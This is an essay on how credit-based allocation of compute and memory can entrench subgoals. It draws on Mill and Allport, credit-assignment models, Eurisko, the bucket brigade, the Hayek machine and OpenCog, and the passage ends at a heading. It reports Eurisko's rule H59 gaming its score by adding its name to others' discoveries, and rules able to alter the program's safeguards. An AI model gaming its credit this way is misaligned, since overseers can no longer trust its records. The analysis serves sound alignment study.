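# How allocating attention, memory and compute by past usefulness can entrench subgoals

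## What it means for a subgoal to become entrenched

A subgoal is something that a person, an animal or a program pursues because it should help with something else. For example, someone who wants comfort may save money to pay for it. Usually the pursuit ends when it is no longer needed, but sometimes it continues. The person may have enough money and keep saving without ever buying the comforts. The saving has then become entrenched, meaning that it still takes up time and steers behaviour but no longer serves the goal behind it.

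Minds and programs have limited attention, memory and computing time to divide among the things they could work on. A sensible policy, which many designed systems follow in some form, is to favour whatever has helped before. But a subgoal that has been useful for a long time has the best record, so it gets the most resources, and it may keep getting them because of that record after it stops being useful. How serious this problem becomes depends mostly on what earns a subgoal credit in a given system and what can take that credit away.

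### Mill's money and Allport's sailor

The money example comes from John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill wrote that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of pebbles and is worth only what it buys. Yet people often want to possess money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill attributed this to association, because money accompanies the satisfaction of so many other desires that people come to desire it directly. He thought habit could have a similar effect. The will to do something grows out of desire, but in time it "passes out of the dominion of its parent", and people then continue out of habit, sometimes against their deliberate preference.

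Mill was not alarmed by this, since a means that outlasts its purpose can be good to have. He wanted people to love virtue for itself, and he wanted the will to do right to become a habit because other people need to be able to rely on it.

G. E. Moore objected in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that if people desire money for itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire, as Mill had set out to prove it was. Mill had argued that money had become a part of these people's happiness. The dispute matters little here, because an observer can check whether a pursuit survives the loss of its original purpose without deciding what happiness consists of.

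In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) generalized from such cases. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but continue independently of them, which he called functional autonomy. The bond that remains is "historical, not functional". For example, a sailor first goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker who no longer needs a seaman's wage, but he still craves the sea. Similarly, a businessman who has been financially secure for years works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans.

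William McDougall, who traced all motives to instinct, had already raised a good objection to an earlier version of the idea. If practised means turn into motives, perfected skills such as getting dressed should acquire ever more driving force, but they don't. Allport partly conceded the point. He accepted that a learner driver has a real impulse to master driving, but that the skill becomes a mere tool again once it is automatic. Only pursuits that are never finished, such as science or a craft, keep supplying their own motive. On his account, then, repetition is not enough to entrench something.

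His everyday cases are also weaker evidence than they seem. The banker may miss the company or the open air, and returning to sea would then still serve a purpose, though a different one from before.

Writers on artificial intelligence have since renamed the phenomenon. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), calls it a *subgoal stomp* when a subgoal overrides the goal above it. Pei Wang, in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, uses *goal alienation* for a derived goal that becomes an end in itself and sometimes blocks the goal it came from. Wang thinks this is inevitable in any truly intelligent system, while Yudkowsky sees it as an avoidable error.

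### What counts as entrenchment

A *subgoal* is a goal adopted for the sake of another goal, its *parent goal*. A subgoal is *entrenched* when it keeps drawing resources or steering behaviour after it has stopped serving its parent goal. *Displacement* is the stronger case, in which the subgoal overrides its parent goal when the two conflict. Allport's banker, who longs for the sea without much harm to himself, is an example of entrenchment. The businessman who ruins himself is an example of displacement if he went into business for security.

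A designer's mistake can look much like an entrenched subgoal from outside. *Subgoal Stomp*, a LessWrong wiki entry, gives the case of a software manager who pays a bonus for every bug found and fixed, and whose staff then collaborate to produce plenty of easy bugs. The manager wanted good software but rewarded a means to it as if it were the end. As far as the bonus went, the staff never had good software as their goal, so they had no subgoal that outlived the goal it served.

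Ordinary usefulness is harder to rule out as the reason a subgoal keeps its resources. A subgoal that still serves some goal ought to keep them, and some subgoals serve nearly every goal. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reviews the AI safety literature, in which acquiring resources and staying in existence repeatedly appear as means to very different ends. Similarly, someone who saved for a house and has bought it still needs savings for illness and old age. Wang argues that a program's derived goal may also be worth pursuing after its parent goal is achieved, abandoned or dormant, because it serves other goals now or will later, and that a system with limited knowledge cannot be sure whether this is the case.

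Persistence alone is therefore weak evidence that a subgoal is entrenched. A subgoal is entrenched only if it persists when no goal it serves, or could reasonably be expected to serve, justifies pursuing it. This is hard to establish, because an outside observer usually knows one of the subgoal's purposes and has to guess at the rest.

### Devaluation and conflict

Watching someone make a choice does not reveal why they made it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of someone who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but care about her health. To find out, one has to change the circumstances and see whether her behaviour changes too.

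The *devaluation test* does this by making the final outcome worthless and then seeing whether the subject still pursues the means to it. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson devised the standard version for rats that pressed levers for food. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, ran versions with people. In one, volunteers learned to press a pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the volunteers so, and brought back the warning signal for that side. Anyone who had been pressing to avoid the shock no longer had a reason to. Neither wrist was shocked during the test, so the volunteers could act only on what they already knew.

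A subject can fail this test for more than one reason. De Wit and colleagues point out that to pass, a subject must know which action brings which outcome and be able to weigh the outcome against its present needs. A subject that keeps pressing may have a powerful habit, or it may simply be bad at weighing outcomes against needs. Similarly, a program that fails may have come to treat the means as an end, or it may be using a stored estimate that has not been updated.

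Devaluing the outcome also leaves the subject with nothing to lose, so devaluation can detect entrenchment but not displacement. Detecting displacement requires a *conflict test*, in which pursuing the subgoal prevents the subject from achieving the parent goal. Balleine describes a closely related laboratory procedure in *Corticostriatal Intrusions*. Experimenters raise the chance that a reward arrives without the action until acting makes no difference, then raise it further, so that acting prevents the reward. A subject that keeps acting loses the reward it was acting for.

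When a system pursues a subgoal at the expense of its top goal, the result is evidence about its goals only if the system could detect the conflict. Yudkowsky notes that a program can wreck its own top goal merely because it did not plan far enough ahead, like someone who puts on shoes before socks. Better foresight would fix that mistake.

### Who gets the credit

To favour what has helped, a system must first work out what helped. *Credit assignment* means deciding which earlier parts of a process deserve credit or blame for an outcome. Marvin Minsky illustrates the main choice in credit assignment with a story in *Local Responsibility*, section 7.7 of *The Society of Mind* (1986). Alice, who owns a wholesale store, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells the salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles lands a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and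 the firm cannot deliver. Bill should have checked the stock, and Minsky asks whether Charles should be rewarded.

Under *local credit*, which rewards a part for satisfying its immediate supervisor, Charles should be rewarded because he did what Bill asked. Under *global credit*, which rewards a part only when the top-level goal is served, he gets nothing because the only result for Alice was an angry customer.

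Minsky gives good reasons to choose local credit over global credit. Local credit is easier to build because each award depends only on a part and its supervisor, while global credit needs machinery to trace an unbroken chain of accomplished subgoals up to the top goal. Local credit also lets many parts improve at once. Global credit is given so rarely that parts often learn nothing from their experience, and the whole system learns more slowly. Minsky recommends the global scheme when mistakes are very dangerous or there is plenty of time, and observes that it might eventually teach Charles to check the inventory himself.

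This bears directly on entrenchment because, under local credit, Charles's record keeps improving as long as Bill is pleased, whether or not there are any radios.

Even correct credit can do harm if it isn't tied to the situation in which the action helped. Someone building a tower of blocks may find it useful to push one block aside to make room for another. Pushing deserves credit for that, but Minsky remarks that a builder who concludes that pushing is useful in general will never build another tower.

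### The suspected loop

With credit in place, the suspicion about past usefulness comes down to a loop:

1. A part of the system (a rule, a memory, a subgoal) helps to reach some goal.
2. The system gives that part credit.
3. Because the part has more credit, the system gives it more attention, storage or running time.
4. With more running time, the part has more chances to help.
5. It helps again, and earns more credit.

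Every step here is reasonable while the part is still useful. The problem begins when it stops being useful, because its share of resources in step 3 depends on accumulated credit, which reflects past usefulness. The alternatives get little running time, so the system learns little about how good they are.

Yudkowsky considered a version of this idea and thought it confused. An AI might well devote extra computing power to methods that have worked before, but giving a thought more processing should not make the system judge it more desirable. That seems right for a program that checks each action against an explicit top goal, but the check offers less protection if it needs running time itself. When one subgoal takes nearly all of that time, the program seldom consults the parent goal, and the subgoal guides its actions even though the official goal remains unchanged in memory. Allocating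 compute by past usefulness therefore leads more directly to entrenched subgoals than to any change in what the system values.

### Luck in Pólya's urn

The loop can also turn luck into a lasting advantage, which economists call "lock-in". The standard model is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. The proportion of red balls always settles to a limit, but the limit is random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely (Pemantle, 2007, *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*). One urn may settle at 12% red and the next at 71%.

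The first few draws have the most influence on the final shares. The colour drawn first ends up in the majority three times in four, and a colour that wins the first three draws ends up there fifteen times in sixteen. If balls stand for credit and draws for running time, the urn describes two equally good parts that earn credit whenever they run, and whose permanent shares depend on early luck.

A small change to the rules removes the lock-in. In Bernard Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. Pemantle notes that even if the drawn colour gets 1,000 new balls and the other colour gets 1, the proportion of red still tends to one half. But this can be extremely slow. At 1,000 to 1, halving the average gap between red's share and one half takes about 10^150 times as many draws as the urn has already had. At 10 to 1, it takes about 45 times as many. An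 allowance for the losing side therefore works, but it has to be large enough to take effect within a practical number of draws.

### A part that has stopped earning

Entrenchment requires one option to stop being useful, whereas both colours in Pólya's urn stay equally good throughout. Suppose a system divides running time between two parts in proportion to their credit. Part A has 100 units from past successes but no longer earns any. Part B is new, starts with 1 unit, and earns another for every step it runs.

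When B has *x* units, its share of each step is *x*/(*x* + 100), and since it earns one unit per step of running time, its credit grows at that same rate:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*/(*x* + 100)

Starting from *x* = 1, the time B needs to reach *x* units is

*t* = (*x* − 1) + 100 ln *x*

B needs about 560 steps to match A's 100 units. B runs for 99 of them, and A runs for the other 461 without achieving anything. If the system had ignored the record and given both parts equal time, B would have needed about 200 steps. Most of the delay comes at the start, when B gets only one step in 101.

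The time B needs to overcome A's lead grows somewhat faster than the lead itself. If A had 1,000 units, B would need about 7,900 steps, so a lead ten times as large takes fourteen times as long to overcome.

Now let all credit, B's included, decay by 1% a step. B draws level after about 190 steps, when each part has roughly 15 units left. Decay shrinks both parts' credit by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. But it makes the total smaller, so each new unit B earns counts for more. Decay makes a bigger difference later on, since B gets nine-tenths of the running time after about 280 steps with decay and about 1,580 without. The drawback is that decay also erases the credit of good parts that happen to be idle. A useful rule that nobody needs for 460 steps keeps only 1% of its credit.

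In every version so far, A's share of the time shrinks, because B always gets some turns and each one increases B's share. A therefore delays B but doesn't shut it out permanently. Pemantle reports the general result that when two options succeed at different rates and only success earns credit, the better one always takes over eventually. But if B succeeds 60% of the time and A 50%, cutting A's share to a tenth of its present size takes about a million times as many steps as have already gone by, so A's entrenchment is effectively permanent in any system with a finite life.

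A few changes to the rules can turn delay into capture, or into something indistinguishable from it.

The mildest case is having no decay. A's head start is then limited only by the length of its history, and a million units of past credit would delay B by nearly 15 million steps. With 1% decay, a part that earns at most one unit a step can never hold more than 100 units, which limits the delay.

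Entrenchment is worse when rivals get no trials. If A, the part with the most credit, takes every turn, B never runs and so never earns credit. Reducing all credit at the same rate doesn't help B, because the ratio between them stays the same. Deducting 1% of A's credit for each turn it takes would work, bringing A below B after 459 turns. Under an intermediate rule that shares time in proportion to the square of credit, B needs about 10,000 steps to catch up with an A that has stopped earning credit. If both parts still earn credit, Pemantle's survey shows that reinforcement this steep can lock the process into one choice permanently.

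The last and most serious change is to let A influence the scoring. Suppose A earns a unit whenever it runs, either because it sets the criterion for success or because credit is local and its supervisor is still satisfied, as Bill was with Charles. A does nothing for the parent goal, but the record doesn't show this. Pólya's urn then describes the two parts again, with 100 balls for A and 1 for B, and the chance that B's share settles above one half is about one in 10^30. With 1% decay a step, one part eventually takes all the running time, and the chance that it is B is one in 101.

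## Early programs that scored or paid their own rules

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford from 1976, was an early working example of the suspected loop. It scored each of its own rules, and those scores helped decide what the program did next. Two later designs, the bucket brigade and the Hayek machine, replaced scores with payments. All three could keep a rule that was no longer useful, but some of their best-known problems came from rules that earned credit without ever being useful.

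### Worth and the agenda in Eurisko

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas in a subject by altering old ones and testing the results. It worked on subjects ranging from number theory to circuit design, and became famous for designing the fleets that won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982.

Eurisko stored each concept as a *unit*, a record made up of named *slots*. A slot called Worth estimated how valuable the concept was, on a scale from 0 to 1000. The unit for the union of two sets, for example, had a Worth of 650. Eurisko's heuristics, which were if-then rules of thumb, were units too. They had their own Worth numbers and could examine, alter or delete one another.

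Worth could fall as well as rise. In the wargame, the unit for energy guns started with a Worth of 500. Dozens of simulated battles showed that a ship with enough armour was immune to these guns. After that, almost all ships carried that armour, ships with energy guns kept losing, and the gun's Worth fell to 100. A separate number recorded how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's research. It fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time on analogies between energy guns and other weapons, which produced little of use.

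Eurisko chose its work from an *agenda*, a list of tasks ranked by priority. Before starting the top task, it rechecked the reasons for doing it, because reasons often become outdated. If the task's rating had dropped, Eurisko moved it down the list. Otherwise, it gathered the rules that might help. Other things being equal, it preferred rules with higher Worth and gave older rules a small advantage over new ones.

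In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding Lenat's Stanford files in a public archive in 2023, after Lenat's death had lifted the password protection. In a trace of a test run from 20 March 1981, Lenat (1981) recorded a task with a priority of 703, to look for specialized versions of a rule called H1. The entry ends with "CreditTo H1" because H1 had proposed the task. The program code printed in the trace sets the priority of such a task to the average of the Worth of the unit to be studied and the Worth of the rule proposing the study. A rule with high Worth therefore got more running time for its proposals, which is the third step of the loop.

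Eurisko also used credit to identify rules to remove. One heuristic looked for creators whose products had led to nothing useful. When a creator's Worth had fallen to 175 or less, the heuristic ran a set of hindsight rules to draw a lesson from the failure, then deleted the creator. In another case, Eurisko broadened a successful rule by changing an "and" in its conditions to "or". The new version passed the preliminary relevance check much more often but was actually relevant no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted it and wrote new rules against making such changes.

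Lenat did much of the rule selection himself. Each morning, after the program had run overnight, he removed rules he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for the first tournament win.

### Copies that voted for each other

H1 recommended making specialized versions of any rule that was only occasionally useful. In the March 20 run, Eurisko applied H1 to itself and produced five near-copies. Some of the changes were trivial, such as a shorter description or a different setting for when to print a message. When H1 came up again, the original and its copies each added a task to the agenda to specialize H1. Eurisko then spent 87 tasks in a row on H1 and its copies, by which time there were 42 of them. Meanwhile, H1's own Worth rose from 705 to 713.

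The copies also made a weak case look strong. In a run four days later, Lenat (1981) recorded six nearly identical conjectures in favour of specializing another rule, H5. A task supported by a single conjecture had a priority of about 709. Eurisko counted the repeated conjectures as separate reasons, which raised the priority to the maximum of 1000.

By 29 March Eurisko had a rule, H19, that destroyed any new unit indistinguishable from an old one. The trace of that run, also from Lenat (1981), shows the remedy's limits. H19 compared only the slots that defined a unit, so it caught a copy with a reworded description but missed a copy of H1 that differed only in its print setting. H19 had a Worth of just 150, and when Eurisko made a copy of it with a Worth of 814, H19 destroyed the copy as a duplicate.

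The copies gained influence because the program counted repetition as support, not because they had been useful before, so this isn't entrenchment in the strict sense. But the effect on the agenda was much the same, because work that achieved nothing crowded out everything else for dozens of tasks.

### H59

The best-known case is H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko created for itself. It quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not see what made it so good. He then monitored it closely and found that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

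This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard written there. Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

H59 raised its score by adding its name to other rules' discoveries, which is a different fault from staying in use after its purpose has gone. The energy gun's record declined because new battles kept testing it. H59's record improved whenever another rule did good work, so neither fresh evidence nor a steady decay of old credit would have removed it. The only remedy was to check whether H59 had contributed to the discoveries credited to it. Lenat checked because he noticed its score of 999. A rule that added its name to only a few discoveries might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

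The protected code guarded the record of what each rule had done, but it could not make the rules sensible. In another experiment, Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. By luck, one of the first heuristics it eliminated was itself.

### Paying for the right to act

H59 gained credit without taking any from the other rules. John Holland, the computer scientist who developed genetic algorithms, designed a scheme in which a rule has to pay before it can act. He described it in *Escaping Brittleness* (1986) and called it the *bucket brigade*, after the line of people who pass buckets of water to a fire.

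The bucket brigade runs inside a *classifier system*, a program made of many if-then rules that communicate by posting short messages. When a message matches a rule's condition, the rule bids a fraction of its *strength*, or stock of credit, for the right to act. Each winner transfers its bid to the rules that posted the messages it matched, since those messages enabled it to act. A reward from outside the system goes to the rules that are active when it arrives.

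Suppose a robot needs three rules to get food: one picks up a key, one unlocks a door with it, and one takes the food behind the door. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and gives up a tenth of its strength as a bid, so each bids 10 in the first round. The door rule's bid goes to the key rule, and the food rule's bid goes to the door rule. The key rule's bid leaves the system because no earlier rule helped it. The key and door rules end the round at 100, while the food rule gives up 10, receives a reward of 20 for the food, and ends at 110.

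In the second round the food rule bids 11, so the door rule makes a profit of 1. In the third round the door rule bids 10.1, and the key rule makes its first profit, of 0.1.

| Food available | Key rule | Door rule | Food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After round 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| After round 2 | 100 | 101 | 119 |
| After round 3 | 100.1 | 102.8 | 127.1 |
| After round 10 | 107.0 | 126.4 | 165.1 |
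| After round 50 | 188.8 | 196.6 | 199.5 |

All three strengths settle at 200. Each rule then gives up 20 and receives 20, so the rule that picks up the key now receives the full value of the food.

Now suppose the food runs out. The food rule goes on paying the door rule and gets nothing back.

| Food gone | Key rule | Door rule | Food rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| After round 1 | 200 | 200 | 180 |
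| After round 2 | 200 | 198 | 162 |
| After round 3 | 199.8 | 194.4 | 145.8 |
| After round 10 | 186.0 | 147.2 | 69.7 |
| After round 30 | 82.3 | 36.7 | 8.5 |

The food rule loses half its strength in 7 rounds, the door rule in 17 and the key rule in 27. The key rule is furthest from the reward and weakens most slowly because the door rule still has strength to pass back to it. For about two dozen rounds, the robot has a strong rule for fetching a key that no longer leads to anything. The key rule gained its strength by helping, and it stays entrenched only until the scheme takes that strength away.

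The delay depends on how often the chain runs. A rule gives up strength only when it acts, so if a chain ran once a year, its first rule would take 27 years to lose half its strength. Designers of classifier systems often add a small tax on every rule, which also weakens idle rules.

A tax is also needed to weaken rules that pay each other in a loop. For example, one rule might open a door and another close it, so that each sets the stage for the other and they pay each other in turn. If they grew strong while something outside rewarded them, then without a tax they keep their combined strength after the reward stops, and they can go on opening and closing the door until a stronger rule outbids one of them. With a tax of 1% a round, their combined strength would halve in about 69 rounds.

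### Long chains and parasites

Credit moves back along a chain as slowly as it drains away. In a chain of ten rules with the same numbers, the first rule needs about 97 rounds to get halfway from its starting strength of 100 to its final 200. Until then it receives little credit for its part in the result, and a new rule that leads to no reward may outbid it and break the chain. In *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989), Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg listed the difficulty of forming and keeping long chains among the method's main problems.

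Holland's remedy was a *bridging rule*, which an early rule activates and which stays active until the reward arrives. The bridging rule receives a share of the reward directly, and the next time the chain runs, its bid goes to the early rule that activated it. Credit therefore reaches the start of the chain without passing through every rule in between. The loss of a reward would reach the early rule in the same way, so bridging should reduce entrenchment as well as speed up learning.

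But a rule that only stays active until payment arrives looks a lot like a *parasite*, a rule that collects credit without helping. Suppose a fourth rule posts the same message as the door rule, at the same moment, without touching the door. The food rule matches both messages and splits its payment of 20 between them. The door rule now receives 10 a round instead of 20, and its strength sinks from 200 towards 100. Its bid falls too, so the key rule's strength also sinks towards 100. If only the environment activates the parasite, it pays nothing to the other rules and settles at the same strength as the door and key rules.

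A parasitic rule of this kind is a milder version of H59. It receives reward because the system treats a matching message as proof that the rule helped. Like H59, it can be useless from the start. If the reward stopped, the parasite would lose out along with the rules that do help, but as long as the reward continues, it keeps receiving a share.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum, a researcher at the NEC Research Institute, thought such failures came from badly designed economic rules. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) he described the Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek. It is a population of small programs, called agents, that trade the right to act.

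Only one agent at a time owns the world, meaning the problem in its current state. The machine repeatedly auctions the world, and the highest bidder pays its bid to the previous owner. The new owner may change the world before the next auction, for example by moving a block. The agent that owns the world when an outside reward arrives keeps the reward. An agent that runs out of money leaves the population, while rich agents fund new ones, often altered copies of themselves.

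Suppose an agent buys the world for 12, makes a useful move, and sells it for 15 to another agent that can finish the job. The first agent earns 3 because its move made the world worth more. An agent that buys the world for 12 and does nothing can usually sell it for only about 12.

Baum set two conditions for this to work. Under *property rights*, everything has an owner, and no agent can change the world or collect a reward without buying it first. Under *conservation of money*, payments only move money between agents, and new money enters only as outside reward. Baum argued that when both hold, an agent can make a lasting profit only by increasing the whole system's reward.

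Each condition blocks a different way of profiting without helping. The parasite in the robot's chain breaks property rights because it collects half of the food rule's payment without having bought anything from the door rule, although the payment creates no money. Conservation would fail if, for example, the machine charged each buyer 11 but credited the seller with 12. Two agents could then sell an unchanged world back and forth, together gaining 1 with every sale. H59 exploited both gaps, since it received a share in discoveries it had never bought, and its gain was not deducted from any other rule's account.

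Baum tested Hayek on blocks-world problems, a standard test of planning. The program must build a stack of coloured blocks to match a given one, moving one block at a time with limited space to put the others down. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of blocks, because a correct solution may take a long series of moves and a random series almost never earns the reward. Baum found that Hayek solved more complex blocks-world problems than any earlier learning program. When he supplied some simple features and rewarded partial progress, it learned to solve problems of any size efficiently.

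These results support the claim that agents with no view of the whole can build long chains when the payments are right. They are weaker evidence about whether an agent lasts after its usefulness ends, since the goal of stacking blocks stayed the same throughout. An agent's savings could probably sustain it for a while. Suppose an agent has saved 1,000 and always bids 20 for a world that it can now sell for only 15. It loses 5 each time, so it can win 200 more auctions before its money runs out. Meanwhile it overpays the agents that sell to it, so they may look useful too. Its savings from past service work like the long record of credit in the earlier two-part example, except that it loses some of them each time it wins an auction.

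Baum's two conditions therefore handle gaming better than delay. If the designer's outside reward favors the wrong thing, the conditions cannot correct the mistake, and honest trade will spread it efficiently through the whole economy. Later designs have used the same economic ideas for other purposes. They include OpenCog's economic attention networks, which give ideas a budget of currency, and markets with proven guarantees.

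### One problem with several answers

The bucket brigade addresses credit assignment, as do the methods that train modern neural networks, though it looks unlike them. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski treats the bucket brigade, backpropagation and Q-learning as answers to this same problem.

*Q-learning* is a method for learning by reward. It keeps an estimate, *Q*, of how much reward will follow from taking a given action in a given situation. After each action it adjusts the estimate:

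*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* + *γ* max *Q*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward just received and max *Q*′ is the highest estimate in the next situation. The learning rate *α* sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount *γ* makes later rewards count for a little less.

The bucket brigade turns out to follow almost the same formula. Call a rule's strength *S*, the fraction it bids *c*, and the payment it receives *P*. After one round its strength is *S* − *cS* + *P*. Its bid is *b* = *cS*, so the bid changes as follows:

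*b* ← *b* + *c*(*P* − *b*)

The payment *P* consists of any outside reward plus the next rule's bid. If the highest bidder always wins, that bid corresponds to max *Q*′, the highest estimate. A bid is therefore a running prediction of the reward to come, and the fraction *c* is the learning rate. The bucket brigade lacks the discount *γ*. If *γ* were 0.9, the two rules that open and close a door could not support each other indefinitely, because a tenth of the value would disappear each time one paid the other.

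*Backpropagation* passes back a different kind of information. A neural network computes its output from many adjustable numbers, called weights. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect that error. This is possible because the programmer knows every step of the calculation. A weight that has no effect on the output gets no credit, so backpropagation has no equivalent of the parasite that is paid merely for being present. But a weight that has stopped affecting the output also gets no correction, so it keeps its old value unless a separate rule shrinks unused weights.

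Demski argues that every method of assigning credit, even one usually described as model-free, needs some assumption about how actions lead to results. Backpropagation relies on a known formula, and Q-learning assumes that its description of the situation includes everything that matters to future reward. The bucket brigade assumes that whichever rule posted a matching message helped. The parasite gains credit where that assumption is false, and H59 gained credit because Eurisko similarly assumed that every name on a list of discoverers belonged to a discoverer.

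A rule can also outlast its usefulness because the estimate of its value is out of date, without any false assumption of this kind. In Q-learning, an estimate that is too high tends to correct itself, because the program keeps choosing the action and getting less reward than it predicted. An estimate that is too low can last forever, because the program may not try the action again. Once the robot's food has moved to a different room, the robot will gradually stop fetching the key as it repeatedly finds no food. But if it tried the other room once when that room was empty, it may never go back unless something makes it explore.

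## Economic attention networks in OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is an open-source framework for building AI programs, and Ben Goertzel has long worked to develop it into a system with human-level general intelligence. An OpenCog program keeps its knowledge in one large network, which is too big to process all at once. *Economic Attention Networks* (Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) proposed a way to choose which parts to process and which to keep. Every piece of knowledge holds two kinds of artificial money, in amounts that rise and fall with use. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) presents this as a simpler use of economics than Baum's Hayek machine, and one that needs less computation.

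In this design, a piece of knowledge gradually loses money once the program stops using it, so past usefulness alone gives only a temporary advantage. The more serious risk is that other payments can keep supporting something after it has stopped helping.

### Two currencies and a central bank

The network's nodes and links are called *atoms*. An atom can represent an object, a procedure, a goal, or a claim such as "dogs are animals". Each atom has a *short-term importance* (STI), which governs how much processing it gets, and a *long-term importance* (LTI), which governs whether it stays in memory. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) gives the example of a program that is building things out of blocks. Its knowledge of how to read biology abstracts should have low STI for now, but fairly high LTI because the program will probably need it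 again.

A central bank holds any currency that atoms don't hold. When an atom is valuable to a process such as the program's reasoner, the process sends it a signal called *stimulus*, and the bank pays the atom a wage. Atoms pay rent to the bank. The total amount of each currency stays constant unless the program changes it. The atoms with the most STI make up the *attentional focus*, and some rules apply only to them.

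LTI follows similar rules, and a forgetting process deletes whatever has too little of it. In the 2009 design, the program regularly forgets a fixed percentage of the links with the lowest LTI. This could help entrench a subgoal, because if the links that connect an alternative to the parent goal go unused for long enough, the program deletes them and can no longer switch to that alternative.

### What the rent formula implies

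In each cycle, an atom's STI, written *s*, changes as follows:

*s* ← *s* − rent + wages

The program shares out a fixed sum in wages among the atoms that receive stimulus. Rent depends on how an atom compares with the richest atom of recent cycles:

rent = Rent × max(0, log(20*s* / recentMaxSTI) / 2)

Here Rent, with a capital letter, is a setting the designer chooses, and recentMaxSTI is the highest STI any atom has recently held. An atom with zero or negative STI pays no rent.

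Ikle’ and colleagues do not work out how much an atom would pay, but it follows from the formula. With natural logarithms, which their proof uses, the richest atom pays log(20)/2, or about 1.5 times Rent. An atom with a twentieth of the maximum pays nothing, because log(1) is zero. Suppose that Rent is 10 and the recent maximum stays at 1,000. An atom with a steady wage then moves towards the level at which its rent equals its wage:

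| Wage per cycle | STI at which rent equals the wage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 136 |
| 10 | 369 |
| 14 | 822 |
| 20 | none |

The atom that earns 20 never reaches a balance. When its importance matches the recent maximum, its rent is about 15, so it still gains about 5 a cycle. Those gains raise the maximum, which keeps its rent close to 15. Its importance keeps growing until something else takes some away.

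Suppose atom A has 1,000 units of STI and stops earning, while another atom keeps the maximum at 1,000. A loses half its STI in about 37 cycles and nine-tenths in just under 90. Its rent shrinks as its STI falls, so it approaches 50 without falling below it. If a new atom, B, starts with no STI and earns 10 a cycle, it overtakes A after about 60 cycles. Rent removes most of an old advantage fairly quickly, but B earns its wage only if the program already uses it, and a program that gives B little attention may not use it.

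Rent cannot reduce A's holdings below 50 units. Under the formula as printed, they settle slightly above that, because the wage rule also divides a sum among all the atoms that did not receive stimulus. In a network of 1,000 atoms with 20 active, A's holdings would settle at about 52.

Two further controls apply when the total currency held by atoms drifts out of its intended range. The program can reset Rent to roughly the average wage in the focus, which it calculates by dividing the wages it has recently paid by the number of atoms there. An atom at the top then has to earn more than about one and a half times that average to keep gaining. The program can also charge every atom the same tax, which is a good way to clear out small leftover balances but does little to restrain the richest atoms. A tax of 1 unit a cycle would remove A's remaining 50 units in 50 cycles, but would hardly affect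 an atom with 1,000.

### Support from associated atoms

An atom can also gain importance through *diffusion*, a step in which atoms pass some of their STI to other atoms along *Hebbian links*. The weight of a link from one atom to another should estimate how likely the second is to be in the focus when the first is. The MaxSpread setting limits the share of its STI that an atom can pass on in one cycle.

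Diffusion is useful because pieces of knowledge that helped together before may do so again. If the reasoner finds a few atoms from a familiar group useful, the others gain importance, and the reasoner is more likely to try them next. But diffusion can also give importance to an atom that no longer contributes anything.

Suppose B is now useful and its wages keep it at 1,000 units, while A is idle. If B passes 1% of its STI to A each cycle, A receives 10 units, the same as a wage of 10. The table shows that A then settles at 369 instead of 50. At 1.5%, A settles near the maximum. These figures assume that A passes on none of its own STI, which is true under one version of the rules if A is outside the focus.

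This support would fade if the link weakened when A stopped helping. The formula for updating a link's weight *c* is

*c*′ = ConjDecay × conj + (1 − conj) × *c*

where ConjDecay is a setting, and conj is the product of the two atoms' STIs, each divided by the recent maximum. Rearranging it gives

*c*′ = *c* + conj × (ConjDecay − *c*)

The weight therefore moves towards ConjDecay whenever both atoms have positive STI, and the size of their STI affects only how fast it moves. With A at 50 and B at 1,000, conj is 0.05, so the weight moves 5% of the way to ConjDecay each cycle, and a weak link between them gets stronger even though A does nothing.

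The printed formula may contain an error, since an ordinary running average would use ConjDecay in place of conj in the second term. With that correction, the link's weight would fall towards 0.05. But at that weight B could still pass A up to 5% of its STI, or 50 units a cycle, more than three times the highest rent. This would raise A's STI, which would strengthen the link again. If B had many other links, MaxSpread would reduce A's share, perhaps by enough to stop this.

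The underlying problem is that the formula measures whether two atoms are important at the same time, not whether either one helps the other. Once diffusion through a link makes A important, A's importance counts as evidence for that link.

### Welfare and a tax on gains

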